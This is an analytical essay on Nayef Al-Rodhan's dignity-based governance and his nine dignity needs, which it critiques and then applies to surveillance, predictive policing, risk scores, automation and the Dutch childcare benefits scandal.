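# Nayef Al-Rodhan on human dignity as a principle for governing AI

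## The nine dignity needs and the argument for governing by them

Nayef Al-Rodhan is a neuroscientist and philosopher who directs the Geopolitics and Global Futures Department at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation for security training and research. He argues that a government lasts only if it secures the dignity of everyone who lives under it. This dignity consists of nine "dignity needs": reason, security, human rights, accountability, transparency, justice, opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness. He calls government that puts these needs first "dignity-based governance". Al-Rodhan (2021) extended the idea to machines in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that regard for human dignity must be the fundamental goal of AI regulation. However, he developed the nine needs as a test for governments, so their value for judging technology depends a good deal on how well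 they work for judging governments.

In an interview for *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), a series on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Al-Rodhan says he started out as an experimental neuroscientist and neurosurgeon and spent years at the Mayo Clinic, Yale and Harvard before turning to philosophy, history and international relations. The philosophers he credits most are Bertrand Russell and Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century judge, physician and commentator on Aristotle.

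Al-Rodhan introduced the framework in *Sustainable History and the Dignity of Man* (2009), a philosophy of history. Its successor, *Sustainable History and Human Dignity* (Lutterworth Press, 2022), keeps the nine needs and the account of human nature behind them. The later book's opening chapter, *Sustainable History with Dignity and without Directionality* (2022), contrasts his theory with those of Hegel and Francis Fukuyama. Both see history as moving towards freedom, and Fukuyama also sees it as moving towards liberal democracy. Al-Rodhan rejects any fixed destination. He uses "Sustainable History" to mean lasting improvement in human life that rests on a guarantee of dignity for all, and he lists eight requirements for it. The first is meeting the nine needs and the second is dignity-based governance. The others include global justice and a less competitive approach to relations between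 states.

### Dignity as recognition

In *A Neuro-Philosophy of History*, a 2018 essay on the Blog of the APA, Al-Rodhan defines dignity as "not just the absence of humiliation but the presence of recognition". The nine needs specify what recognition requires. Suppose a clerk politely turns someone away from an office that never publishes its rules, hears no appeals and hires nobody from that person's district. The clerk has humiliated nobody, but Al-Rodhan would still find a dignity deficit, his term for a lasting failure to meet one or more of the needs.

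The more influential account of dignity is Kant's. The psychologist Evelin Lindner, in *From Humiliation to Dignity*, quotes his distinction between things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, and things that have a dignity, which cannot be replaced. For Kant, human beings have dignity because they are rational and therefore free. On this view, torturing a prisoner is wrong because the prisoner has as much dignity as anyone else. Al-Rodhan (2026), in *An ideal is worth nothing, unless it can be measured*, grants that the Kantian view was indispensable to human rights law, but he calls it "largely declaratory". It prohibits certain treatment of people but offers little guidance on the institutions that would let them live with dignity.

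The Kantian account of dignity and Al-Rodhan's describe different things, so they aren't really rivals. Kantian dignity is a status that has no degrees, whereas Al-Rodhan's is a condition that governments can improve or damage, and he has tried to score it country by country.

Al-Rodhan has not given up inherent worth altogether. In the 2022 book's chapter on governance, *How Can We Sustainably Govern Ourselves?*, he writes that by dignity he does not mean "exclusively" the inherent worth of every human being, and his account of human rights in the same chapter appeals to that worth. Much of his case for dignity is prudential. He argues that a government that respects it will be more efficient, have a stronger economy and run less risk of revolution and terrorism. He also needs inherent worth, because these benefits don't give a state reason to protect everyone. A small minority with no means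 of making trouble can suffer for generations without threatening the state's stability. If the state owes its members the nine needs anyway, as Al-Rodhan insists when he says "for all, at all times", the reason has to be something about them rather than stability.

### What the nine needs are

Al-Rodhan has defined the needs several times, most fully in the 2022 chapter, the 2018 essay *A Neuro-Philosophy of Dignity-Based Governance* on the Blog of the APA, and an article on the University of Oxford's politics blog. The table combines these definitions with one from his 2021 article on AI and adds the trait of human nature that each need is supposed to balance.

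| Dignity need | What Al-Rodhan means by it | Trait it balances |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Public institutions accept facts and reasoned argument and claim no monopoly on truth | Emotionality |
| Security | People live without constant fear of violence, and the forces that protect them act accountably | Emotionality |
| Human rights | The law protects everyone from degrading treatment and discrimination and recognises their equal worth | Emotionality |
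| Accountability | Leaders answer to the people they serve | Amorality |
| Transparency | Authorities and private companies give clear information about what they do | Amorality |
| Justice | Courts are independent, follow due process and treat all sections of society alike | Amorality |
| Opportunity | Everyone can obtain the means of life, such as food, housing, health care and education | Egoism |
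| Innovation | The state encourages scientific, intellectual and professional growth and leaves room for self-expression | Egoism |
| Inclusiveness | Policy roots out marginalisation, and the people whom a decision affects take part in making it | Egoism |

Most of the nine needs describe a state more readily than a person. People benefit from transparent public procurement, for example, but they don't need it in the plain sense that they need food. Al-Rodhan nevertheless calls all nine "deeply ingrained in our nature". It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people have some basic needs (safety, respect, a livelihood, an outlet for ambition) and that the nine are political arrangements that serve them.

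"Reason" is the entry most likely to mislead, because the word usually names a mental faculty, and Al-Rodhan has used it both in that sense and for a quality of public institutions. A passage from the 2009 book, reproduced in Muslim Heritage's *Book review of Sustainable History and the Dignity of Man* (2011), applies it to individuals, saying that a person who exercises reason and does not simply accept dogma is more likely to lead a dignified life. By 2018 he was applying the idea to institutions. Al-Rodhan (2020), in *A Neurophilosophical Paradigm for a New Enlightenment*, lists reason without defining it, in an essay that otherwise treats reason as something brains do. The 2021 article on AI defines it as "the absence of dogma", especially in regimes that claim to own the truth. The 2022 chapter gives the most exact definition, which is the extent to which public institutions accept facts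 and arguments rather than deliberately spreading falsehoods.

The 2022 definition is the better one to judge his argument by, since it specifies who has to do what. But Al-Rodhan still uses the older sense of reason as a human faculty, as when he worries in the 2021 article that machines which decide on our behalf will undermine "our belief in the value of human reason". A government could fully meet the 2022 definition by publishing sound evidence for every decision and still leave its citizens with hardly any thinking to do.

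### The argument

Al-Rodhan spreads his argument over many works and does not number its steps. It comes to something like this:

1. People are emotional, amoral and egoistic.
2. When governments leave dignity needs unmet, fear and self-preservation take over, and people turn on one another or on the state.
3. The nine needs balance the three traits: reason, security and human rights calm emotion; accountability, transparency and justice counter amorality; opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness channel egoism.
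4. A government that neglects the needs cannot keep the traits in check for long.
5. Therefore only dignity-based governance lasts.

The first premise is his theory of emotional amoral egoism. "Emotional" means that feelings influence all our decisions and often determine them. "Amoral" means that people are born with no notion of good or bad and pick one up from their surroundings. "Egoism" refers to an inborn drive to survive. He sums this up as a "predisposed tabula rasa", a blank slate apart from the survival instinct. To the three traits he adds five motives, which he calls the Neuro P5: power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency (the wish for a long life and a legacy).

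Neuroscience supports the first trait best. The 2018 essay on governance cites research on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in learning fear. Arousal activates certain receptors there, which strengthens the memory of whatever caused it. Acute stress also impairs working memory and planning in the prefrontal cortex, so people fall back on habit. This is good evidence that emotion and reasoning are not separate systems, but much weaker evidence for his claim that we are more emotional than rational. If the two overlap as thoroughly as he says, it is hard to see how anyone would weigh one against the other.

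The other two traits, amorality and egoism, have less experimental support. Research on how people learn fear does not show whether infants have moral leanings, which developmental psychologists still dispute. In an article on dignity in foreign policy, Al-Rodhan denies that humans have innate morality but allows that they have "a predilection for some moral sentiments under particular circumstances". The two positions are close. His account of egoism is not quite consistent either. The 2018 essay on history extends the survival drive to "perhaps" our genetic kin, but a parent who dies for a child is not an egoist in any ordinary sense. The 2026 article describes egoism as "rational self-interest", which fits poorly with the claim that emotion mostly governs humans.

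None of this defeats the argument, because it depends only on the claim that people's behavior varies heavily with their circumstances and gets worse under threat. That claim is far more modest than emotional amoral egoism, and most people would accept it without evidence from neuroscience.

### Unmet needs, fear and the brain

In the University of Oxford article, Al-Rodhan's example of the second premise is the unrest of October 2005 in France. Two teenagers of North African descent died in an electrical substation near Paris while running from the police, and an inquiry later found that they had done nothing wrong. Some of the worst riots in forty years followed. Al-Rodhan attributes them to long-standing alienation in suburbs where an estimated 36% of residents lived below the poverty line, three times the national average. The example is a good illustration, but it cannot show which of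 the nine needs mattered or why other poor suburbs stayed quiet in other years.

*Dignity neuroscience* (2021), by White and Gonsalves, gives a better idea of what brain science can contribute. They look for a basis for universal rights that does not depend on treaties, which governments can leave or ignore. They sort the rights in existing agreements into five types: agency and self-determination, freedom from want, freedom from fear, uniqueness, and unconditionality (the rights belong to everyone without exception). Then they look for features of the human brain that correspond to each type.

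For autonomy, for example, they draw on "yoked-control" experiments, in which one group's choices determine what happens next and a second group goes through the same sequence of events whatever it chooses. Across many such studies, people learn better when they have control, in tasks as different as balancing, speed reading and staying off drugs. In other experiments, when people lose control over something unpleasant, pain feels worse and activity rises in brain regions that process pain and uncertainty. The researchers also conclude that poverty, violence and war can do lasting neurological and psychological harm, according to a summary by Brown University (2021), where both work.

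This supports part of Al-Rodhan's list. Security corresponds closely to freedom from fear, opportunity to freedom from want, and human rights to several of the five types. Transparency and innovation have no obvious counterpart. The experiments are also about individuals who learn, feel pain or fall ill. Showing that such effects lead to riots, and that riots lead to the fall of governments, takes evidence from history and political science that these experiments can't provide.

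The brain data also do not provide the argument's moral premise. White and Gonsalves start from the intrinsic value of each person and reason that respecting that value means respecting the person's health and development. From there, neuroscience can offer a good deal of evidence about what harms people, but it cannot establish the moral premise, either for them or for Al-Rodhan.

### Three traits, nine needs

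The third premise is the most distinctive part of the theory and the least well supported. Each pairing has a rationale. Security calms emotion because frightened people attack first. Human rights protect people from degrading treatment. Fair courts reward cooperation and deter abuse, which matters if people have no innate moral sense. Opportunity and innovation give ambition a useful outlet, and inclusiveness prevents resentment among those left behind.

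But almost any other pairing could be justified too. Resentment is an emotion, so inclusiveness could just as well go in the first group. Accountability restrains selfish rulers, so it could count as a check on egoism. Al-Rodhan himself writes in a 2020 essay that power acts on the brain's dopamine system like an addictive drug, and that only checks and balances, separated powers and term limits can contain people who have it. In 2026 he adds that the nine needs form a system in which weakness in one spreads to others. That is plausible, and it makes three separate groups of three look even more like a way of arranging the material.

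In his 2018 essay on governance, Al-Rodhan says that the connections between needs and traits can be "operationalized and verified in practice", and points to a scale on which he had scored fifteen countries from 1 to 5 for each need. Sweden, Japan and the United States came out best. The scale cannot verify these connections because it measures only the needs, not how emotional, amoral or egoistic a country's people are or how they behave.

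The scale also doesn't separate the needs well. Human rights belongs to the group that balances emotion and justice to the group that balances amorality, yet the scale takes both from a single category in the Fund for Peace's index of fragile states. It measures reason by Freedom House's rating of civil liberties, though a country can protect free speech well and still have a government that lies. Al-Rodhan has not reported a real test of the groupings, which would check whether countries strong in one group and weak in another have the particular problems the theory predicts.

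### Does dignity predict lasting success?

Al-Rodhan concludes that *only* dignity-based governance lasts, and part of this is true by definition. He defines Sustainable History as progress that rests on guaranteed dignity, so no government can achieve it without dignity, whatever the historical record shows. The interesting claim is the empirical one, that governments fall if they neglect the nine needs.

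His evidence for that is mainly historical. The Soviet bloc had impressive armies and space programmes, but it wore away its citizens' sense of worth and collapsed. In the 2020 essay he makes the general claim that ideas and regimes that repeatedly ignored human nature and dignity have failed, "even if sometimes it took decades or longer". That claim is nearly impossible to refute because it has no time limit, and any surviving regime that ignores dignity may yet fall. He is bolder in the article on foreign policy, where he says that such systems once took centuries to give way, then decades, and will in future take just years, because instant communication speeds everything up. That version could turn out to be false, though he attaches no countries or dates to it.

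China shows the difficulty. Al-Rodhan notes that it had a reported 180,000 protests in 2010, along with limited freedoms and forced relocations, yet no counterpart to the Arab Spring. He explains this partly by the opportunities the state continued to offer. He may well be right, but then a government can make up for shortfalls in some needs by meeting others well. Al-Rodhan would have to specify how far this can go before anyone could use his theory to predict which governments will last.

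He also makes a stronger, statistical-sounding claim in the 2022 chapter, that dignity is "the single best predictor of sustainable improvements in the human condition". In 2018 the predicted outcome was sustainable governance, and in 2020 it was peace and social cooperation. Showing that dignity is the best predictor of any of these would require measuring it in many countries and later checking whether it forecast the outcome better than rivals such as national income or a history of civil war. The fifteen-country scale measures dignity only once, using other organisations' figures from 2014 and 2015, and includes no later outcome to compare it with.

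In the same sentence of the 2022 chapter, he complains that most indexes of good governance leave dignity out. If they do, nobody has had the data to show that dignity is the best predictor of anything. But if dignity is just the sum of the nine needs, the indexes already cover it, since his own scale consists entirely of their figures. The chapter also cites a United Nations list of eight features of good governance that includes accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and the rule of law.

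By 2026 he had taken the first side. He now argues that existing measures overlook whether people *feel* respected and included, and he proposes a Global Dignity Index to measure this. The proposal is reasonable, and it amounts to an admission that the predictor claim is still a hypothesis. Parts of the claim are likely to be true, since it would be surprising if fair courts and basic security did nothing for a country's prospects. But there is no evidence yet that dignity is the "single best" predictor.

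### Is the word too vague?

Some critics would drop the term "dignity" altogether. Schopenhauer called it "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists", and Lindner, who defends the concept, reports similar complaints from two modern critics. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argues that dignity in medicine means nothing beyond respect for persons, which consists of obtaining voluntary, informed consent and keeping confidences. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds the term not practical or specific enough, and prefers autonomy.

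The list of nine needs makes dignity easier to defend against Pinker's criticism. One can check whether a court is independent or whether a ministry publishes its records. The list also includes needs that autonomy does not obviously cover, such as living without fear of violence. It places Al-Rodhan near Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, whom Lindner counts among the thinkers who tie dignity to what people are able to do and be.

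Macklin's objection is harder to answer, even though she had medicine in mind. If dignity consists of justice, security, accountability and six other things, we could talk about those nine and leave dignity out. Al-Rodhan would reply that recognition unites them and that they depend on one another. The claim about recognition has some force, because people do put up with poverty more easily than with contempt, and a checklist of institutions can miss the difference. But recognition is the part of his account that he has defined least.

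Some of the vagueness of "dignity" also carries over to the individual needs. Al-Rodhan says that the definition of each need must be both universal and sensitive to culture and history, but he does not say who decides when the two conflict. He also does not rank the needs, so when security calls for secrecy and transparency forbids it, dignity can be used to argue for either.

### How reviewers have received the books

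The longest review of the 2009 book appeared on Muslim Heritage and was written by a research team at the Foundation for Science, Technology and Civilisation. It is mostly summary, with long quotations, and does not test the argument. The foundation already knew Al-Rodhan, who had lectured at one of its meetings, at the Royal Society in London, less than four months before the review appeared.

Al-Rodhan's own website carries endorsements, rather than reviews, from well-known people, including the former US president Jimmy Carter and the sociologist Anthony Giddens. The site's page for *Sustainable History and Human Dignity* prints the same words from both men as its page for the 2009 book, so they can hardly count as judgements on what the second book added.

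The page also has extracts from a review in an academic philosophy journal, which called the 2022 book "remarkable and persuasive". The full review, from 2023, is almost as admiring. The reviewer recommends the chapter on dignity to anyone interested in the concept, but does not examine the neuroscience or the claim about prediction. The one serious difficulty the reviewer raises is that individuals have to interpret and carry out any law, and will do so according to their own preferences and beliefs, so without the right ethos they may undo what the institutions achieve. The reviewer suggests a remedy from virtue ethics. If people are as emotional as Al-Rodhan says, their emotions should be trained, compassion above all, so that officials can serve dignity without acting against their nature. Al-Rodhan's usual answer to flawed rulers is term limits and the separation of powers. Those help,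 but if he is right about human nature, judges and election officials are also emotional, amoral and egoistic.

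## Surveillance, Big Data and the social contract

Phones, cameras and websites record people all the time, and whoever holds the records can combine them to try to predict what people will do. Al-Rodhan calls this "Big Data" and thinks it threatens the basis on which people accept a government at all. He argued this in *The Social Contract 2.0*, published in the Harvard International Review in 2014, and extended the argument to all nine dignity needs in *A Neurophilosophy of Big Data & Civil Liberties* in 2020.

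Social contract theorists such as Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Rawls ask why rational people would give up some of their freedom to live under a state. Their answers differ, but all of them appeal to what people gain from a common political order. Al-Rodhan's argument starts from there:

1. Cooperation under a state is rational only if people are about equally vulnerable and have about equal stakes in the system.
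2. Whoever holds masses of personal data can predict what others will do, and so gains a power and a stake that others lack.
3. Past some threshold the public is at the holder's mercy and has no means of reprisal, so cooperation stops being rational.
4. The law must therefore restrain those who hold a disproportionate share of the data, and people must be able to see that the authorities enforce it.

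The first premise comes from Hobbes, who thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, which gives everybody a reason to make peace. Al-Rodhan thinks human enhancement could undo this equality too. His example for the second premise is Google, which he says knew enough to predict stock-market trends with high accuracy. People at the company claimed to have stopped doing so once they decided it would be illegal. If that is true, Google was not beyond the reach of the law. But outsiders had no way to check that it had stopped, which is a good reason to require visible enforcement, as the fourth premise does.

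### Cooperation between unequals

The first premise is too strong. Parties to political orders have always been unequal, and Hobbes's own theory ends with a sovereign far more powerful than any subject. People cooperate with landlords, banks and kings when the alternative is worse. Someone who distrusts the tax office's databases is still better off paying tax and using the roads than trying to live outside society.

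The 2020 essay has a better version of the argument, based on fairness. Al-Rodhan says people dislike inequality and will accept a loss themselves to punish those who break social norms. If so, they may stop cooperating with a system they find unfair, even when they would gain by staying in it. This claim is more about psychology than rationality, and it is easier to believe. But people can only resent surveillance they know about, so the argument awkwardly implies that surveillance does less damage to the social contract if it is kept secret than if it is disclosed. Al-Rodhan could answer that secrets come out, as the US National Security Agency's did in 2013, and that people resent the deceit as well as the spying.

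He does not say where the threshold in the third premise lies or how to find it. His remark that data can "fortify the possessor against any form of reprisal" suggests testing whether the people on file can find out what the holder knows, challenge it, and get a court to punish abuse. By that test, the remedies against a database matter more than its size, so a short secret watch list might fail even if a tax authority's records of everyone's income passed.

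### Overseeing the overseers

The fourth premise relies on the state, but the state does much of the surveillance itself. The 2014 essay cites the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone and the bulk collection of metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and from where. The state also works closely with the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to the 2020 essay, law enforcement agencies around Salt Lake City gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, access to 40,000 arrest photos and 520,000 case reports so it could map suspected criminals.

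Al-Rodhan replies that someone must be "overseeing the overseers". In 2014 he left open who that would be. In *Major Transformative Technologies and the Five Dimensions of Security* (2020), he proposes independent and parliamentary ethics commissions, multidisciplinary inquiry boards, and protection against leaks of surveillance data to private actors. He also wants every country to amend its constitution "without delay" to protect privacy and civil liberties.

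The commissions would need oversight too, though this need not require an endless chain of overseers if several bodies with different interests can check one another. Constitutional guarantees are useful because a government with a narrow majority usually can't repeal them, but they still have to be enforced. The US constitution prohibited unreasonable searches the whole time the National Security Agency was running its programmes, and courts could do little about programmes that nobody had disclosed.

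### Chicago's "heat list"

Al-Rodhan's main example of predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime, is the Chicago police's "heat list" of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot. The police shut the list down on 1 November 2019, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), but Al-Rodhan's essay of May 2020 describes it in the present tense.

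In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That version gave people higher scores the more often police had arrested them with someone who later died in a homicide, or with an associate of such a person. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list. The researchers followed them for a year and compared them with people of similar age, record and risk who were not on it.

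Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline had begun months earlier. Only 3 of that year's 405 homicide victims were on the list. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine people arrested, against five in the comparison group. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, although it was a tool for finding people in danger.

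Later versions covered far more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years. A gunshot victim with no arrest record got no score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, but only 16.3% were confirmed members in the department's data.

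The list served several dignity needs poorly. It brought no measurable gain in security. It counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person or dismissed the charges, and people who received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. Both practices went against justice and human rights. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that the databases disproportionately covered people of colour. The inspector general noted that the demographics matched those of arrests, but any bias in whom the police arrest passes into the scores.

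The case also shows what overseeing the overseers can achieve. Senior police staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the inspector general found that the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and the prosecutors had all received them. However, this finding was not published until January 2020, after the programme had ended and more than seven years after it began.

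The list is easy to condemn under Al-Rodhan's framework because it did harm and had no benefit. If it had prevented shootings, security would have conflicted with justice and human rights. Al-Rodhan says that laws must balance the state's "need to know" against civil liberties for all, but he does not say how much of either a country may give up.

### Surveillance and the sources of insecurity

Al-Rodhan goes further and claims that no amount of surveillance can "eradicate the sources of insecurity" while inequality, injustice and dignity deficits remain. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, since surveillance doesn't create jobs or reform courts. The more interesting claim is that surveillance won't make people much safer for long unless these problems are also addressed.

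Chicago's failure is weak evidence for this because the police barely tried to use the first list. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations by commanders at management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention it. Most districts just told officers to contact the people listed. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the police carried it out poorly.

Mohler (2015), however, describes field trials in which police patrolled places where software predicted crime. These patrols cut crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols based on human analysts' predictions had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that the software's developers were among the study's authors. If the result holds, police can reduce crime somewhat without remedying any dignity deficit, though the trials do not show whether the reduction would last.

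A proper test of Al-Rodhan's claim would compare similar neighbourhoods over many years, and neither of these studies comes close to that. Some neighbourhoods would get more surveillance, some better housing, jobs and courts, some both, and some neither. If surveillance alone kept violence low for decades in a place with deep dignity deficits, the interesting version of his claim would be false.

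### Scores that predict reoffending

Courts in the United States also use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Al-Rodhan says such scores have on occasion led to especially harsh sentences. In the best-known case, the score's effect is less clear. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high-risk score when sentencing him, but later said the sentence would have been the same without it. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor.

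The same year, the news organisation ProPublica published better evidence of unfairness. It compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both can be true when the two groups have different rates of rearrest. Al-Rodhan's definition of justice requires courts to treat all sections of society alike, but it doesn't specify which of these two reasonable standards of equal treatment to use.

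### Writers who censor themselves

Al-Rodhan's idea of innovation includes room for self-expression, and he worries that people who feel watched will keep their ideas to themselves. He cites a survey, published in PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013), in which 28% of US writers said they had cut back their social media use. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, emailed 6,570 members in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first leaks about the National Security Agency, and 528 completed the survey.

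Al-Rodhan's essay cites the survey's finding that 28% of respondents had curtailed or avoided social media because they thought the government was monitoring them, and that 24% had avoided certain topics on the phone or by email. He leaves out the 16% who had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. That figure matters most for innovation, since a writer who quits social media may even write more. One respondent had dropped the idea of a book on civil defence in the Cold War for fear of how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look. Another, a political cartoonist, remembered surveillance in the Nixon years as an inspiration.

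Only 8% of those who received the email took part, and they may have cared more about surveillance than the rest. PEN America notes that the opposite bias is also possible, because the most worried members may have avoided an online survey about online surveillance. There is also no earlier survey for comparison, and people don't always report their own motives accurately. So the survey is good evidence that some writers censored themselves, but not a reliable measure of how many did.

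PEN America followed it with a survey of 772 writers in 50 countries, completed in late 2014. According to PEN America's *NSA Surveillance is Changing what Journalists in Democracies Feel Comfortable Reporting*, self-censorship in democracies was approaching the level that writers under authoritarian governments reported. This is striking if both groups meant the same thing by self-censorship.

### The law in late 2026

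Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human judgement that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A list like Chicago's, which mixed arrest records with age and drew on officers' knowledge, could be either banned or allowed under this rule. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. For these exceptions, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

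This meets much of what Al-Rodhan asks for, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the force of a treaty, already protects privacy and personal data. But the AI Act does not apply to national security, so it would not cover surveillance like the National Security Agency's, which prompted much of his 2014 essay.

Britain is further behind. Police in England and Wales use facial recognition under general policing powers and data protection, equality and human rights law. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised specific legislation and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that a Police Reform Bill would contain the rules. The existing surveillance commissioner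 supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

The watchdog is the sort of body Al-Rodhan has in mind, if it can inspect police systems and stop unlawful uses. The plan lacks the constitutional guarantee, because a later Parliament could repeal the law like any other. It covers biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", so it may not cover a risk list compiled from arrest records.

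### Personal data as a human right

Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, take up Al-Rodhan's 2014 argument, including his demand for enforceable limits on those who hold too much data. He justifies these limits mainly by the effect on cooperation when some people know far too much about others, whereas they follow Kant and treat personal data as an extension of the person, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Their argument therefore applies even in a perfectly stable society, or when people have clicked "I agree".

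Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues are also more specific, proposing to prohibit six practices: selling especially sensitive data, fully automated decisions with serious consequences, unnecessary intrusive collection, manipulative design that locks users in, opaque transfers to third parties, and retaliation against people who exercise their rights. They want the law to treat what a system infers about someone, such as a risk score, as strictly as what it collects, such as the arrest records behind that score. Most of the six prohibitions, however, suit companies better than intelligence agencies. They also concede that regulators still need workable tests for when a system crosses a "dignity threshold", which remains undefined twelve years after Al-Rodhan's essay.

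## Artificial intelligence and automation judged by the nine needs

Al-Rodhan's essays on Big Data are mainly about what the holders of data can find out. In his 2021 article on AI, he discusses what machines do with data, taking the nine dignity needs one at a time. The table summarises what he says about each need.

| Dignity need | How AI can help | How AI can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Brings rational methods into decisions | Deepfakes blur true and false; machines decide for people or sway them |
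| Security | Better information and encryption | Cyber-attacks on hospitals and other vital services |
| Human rights | Satellite images and social media posts reveal abuses | Mass data collection and surveillance erode privacy |
| Accountability | Helps identify who committed a malicious act | Systems repeat their errors, and the people responsible are hard to trace |
| Transparency | None given | Companies collect data without saying what for, and develop AI out of public view |
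| Justice | Assists investigations, for example through DNA analysis | Biased systems discriminate |
| Opportunity | Creates some jobs and helps some people return to work | Removes other jobs; access to human enhancement may be unfair |
| Innovation | Speeds up research in many fields | Poorer countries may not get the technology |
| Inclusiveness | None given | Tailored content narrows people's views; bias and automation widen inequality |

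He lists no benefits of AI for transparency or inclusiveness, though examples are easy to find. Software can search thousands of pages of public contracts for signs of favouritism, and it can translate a benefits form for someone who has just arrived in the country. A bigger weakness is that he does not estimate the likelihood or severity of any of the effects he lists. A government can learn from the article which effects to look out for, but not whether AI does more good than harm for reason or security.

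### Deepfakes, responsibility and Amazon's recruiting system

Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. In 2021 Al-Rodhan worried that they would weaken trust. His March 2025 essay *Ethics in the Age of AI* makes a better point, that the mere existence of convincing fakes gives politicians cover to question things that are true. For example, a minister filmed taking a bribe could call the video a deepfake. Software that detects fakes is of limited use against this, because the public would have to trust its finding that the video is genuine.

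This minister clearly violates the need for reason as Al-Rodhan defined it in 2022, because an institution is deliberately spreading a falsehood. It is harder to apply that definition to a teenager who fakes a video for fun, even if millions of people believe the video.

On accountability, Al-Rodhan worries that when something goes wrong, nobody can trace the chain of human responsibility. If hospital software recommends the wrong dose, the doctor can blame the software, the hospital the developer, and the developer the data. The law can partly address this by making the hospital liable whatever the cause and leaving it to recover its losses from the developer. The patient then gets compensation, but the hospital may still not know what went wrong or how to prevent it next time.

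Al-Rodhan's example of bias is a system that Amazon developed to find the best engineers, which learned to exclude women. Most of the past applications it was trained on came from men, so it treated typical features of men's CVs as signs of a good engineer. Amazon eventually abandoned it. Al-Rodhan puts the case under accountability, because people who rely too heavily on such systems stop noticing the systems' errors, but it belongs at least as much under justice, opportunity and inclusiveness. One advantage of AI is that a hiring system is much easier to test for this kind of bias than a manager is. An auditor can give the system the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the score changes, whereas a manager would remember the first CV.

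### Automation and retraining

Al-Rodhan expects automation to cut employment in some sectors and create jobs in others. Automation therefore threatens opportunity for those who lose their work, and inclusiveness if the gains go to people who were already well off. He recommends that states invest in "skill-adaptability" programmes, which he says would reduce the risk of rising unemployment.

Employment totals for late 2026 can't show whether he is right about the cause. If office jobs have declined since chatbots spread, AI may be responsible, but so may interest rates, a correction after heavy pandemic hiring, or companies moving work abroad. Stable totals wouldn't settle the question either, because a boom in building data centres could hide losses elsewhere. To attribute a change to AI, economists would have to compare similar firms or occupations that adopted it at different times, and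 check that their employment diverged only after adoption.

Records of redundancies would also miss firms that stop recruiting. His remedy, retraining for displaced employees, would not reach a graduate whom nobody hires, because that person has no old job to retrain from. Retraining also works only if there are jobs afterwards, and it may not restore recognition. A translator who retrains as a warehouse worker may have a secure income and still feel that society has no use for the skill they valued most.

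### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes, and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked:

1. The model learned from past applications, some correct and some incorrect.
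2. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. One of them was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
3. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official.
4. The official, who received no explanation of the score, could label the applicant a fraudster.

Payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature, and this could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If a supposed fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused repayment in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to find fraud.

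Amnesty International attributes only part of this to the model, since officials also searched by nationality themselves. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of such data, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. It received a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

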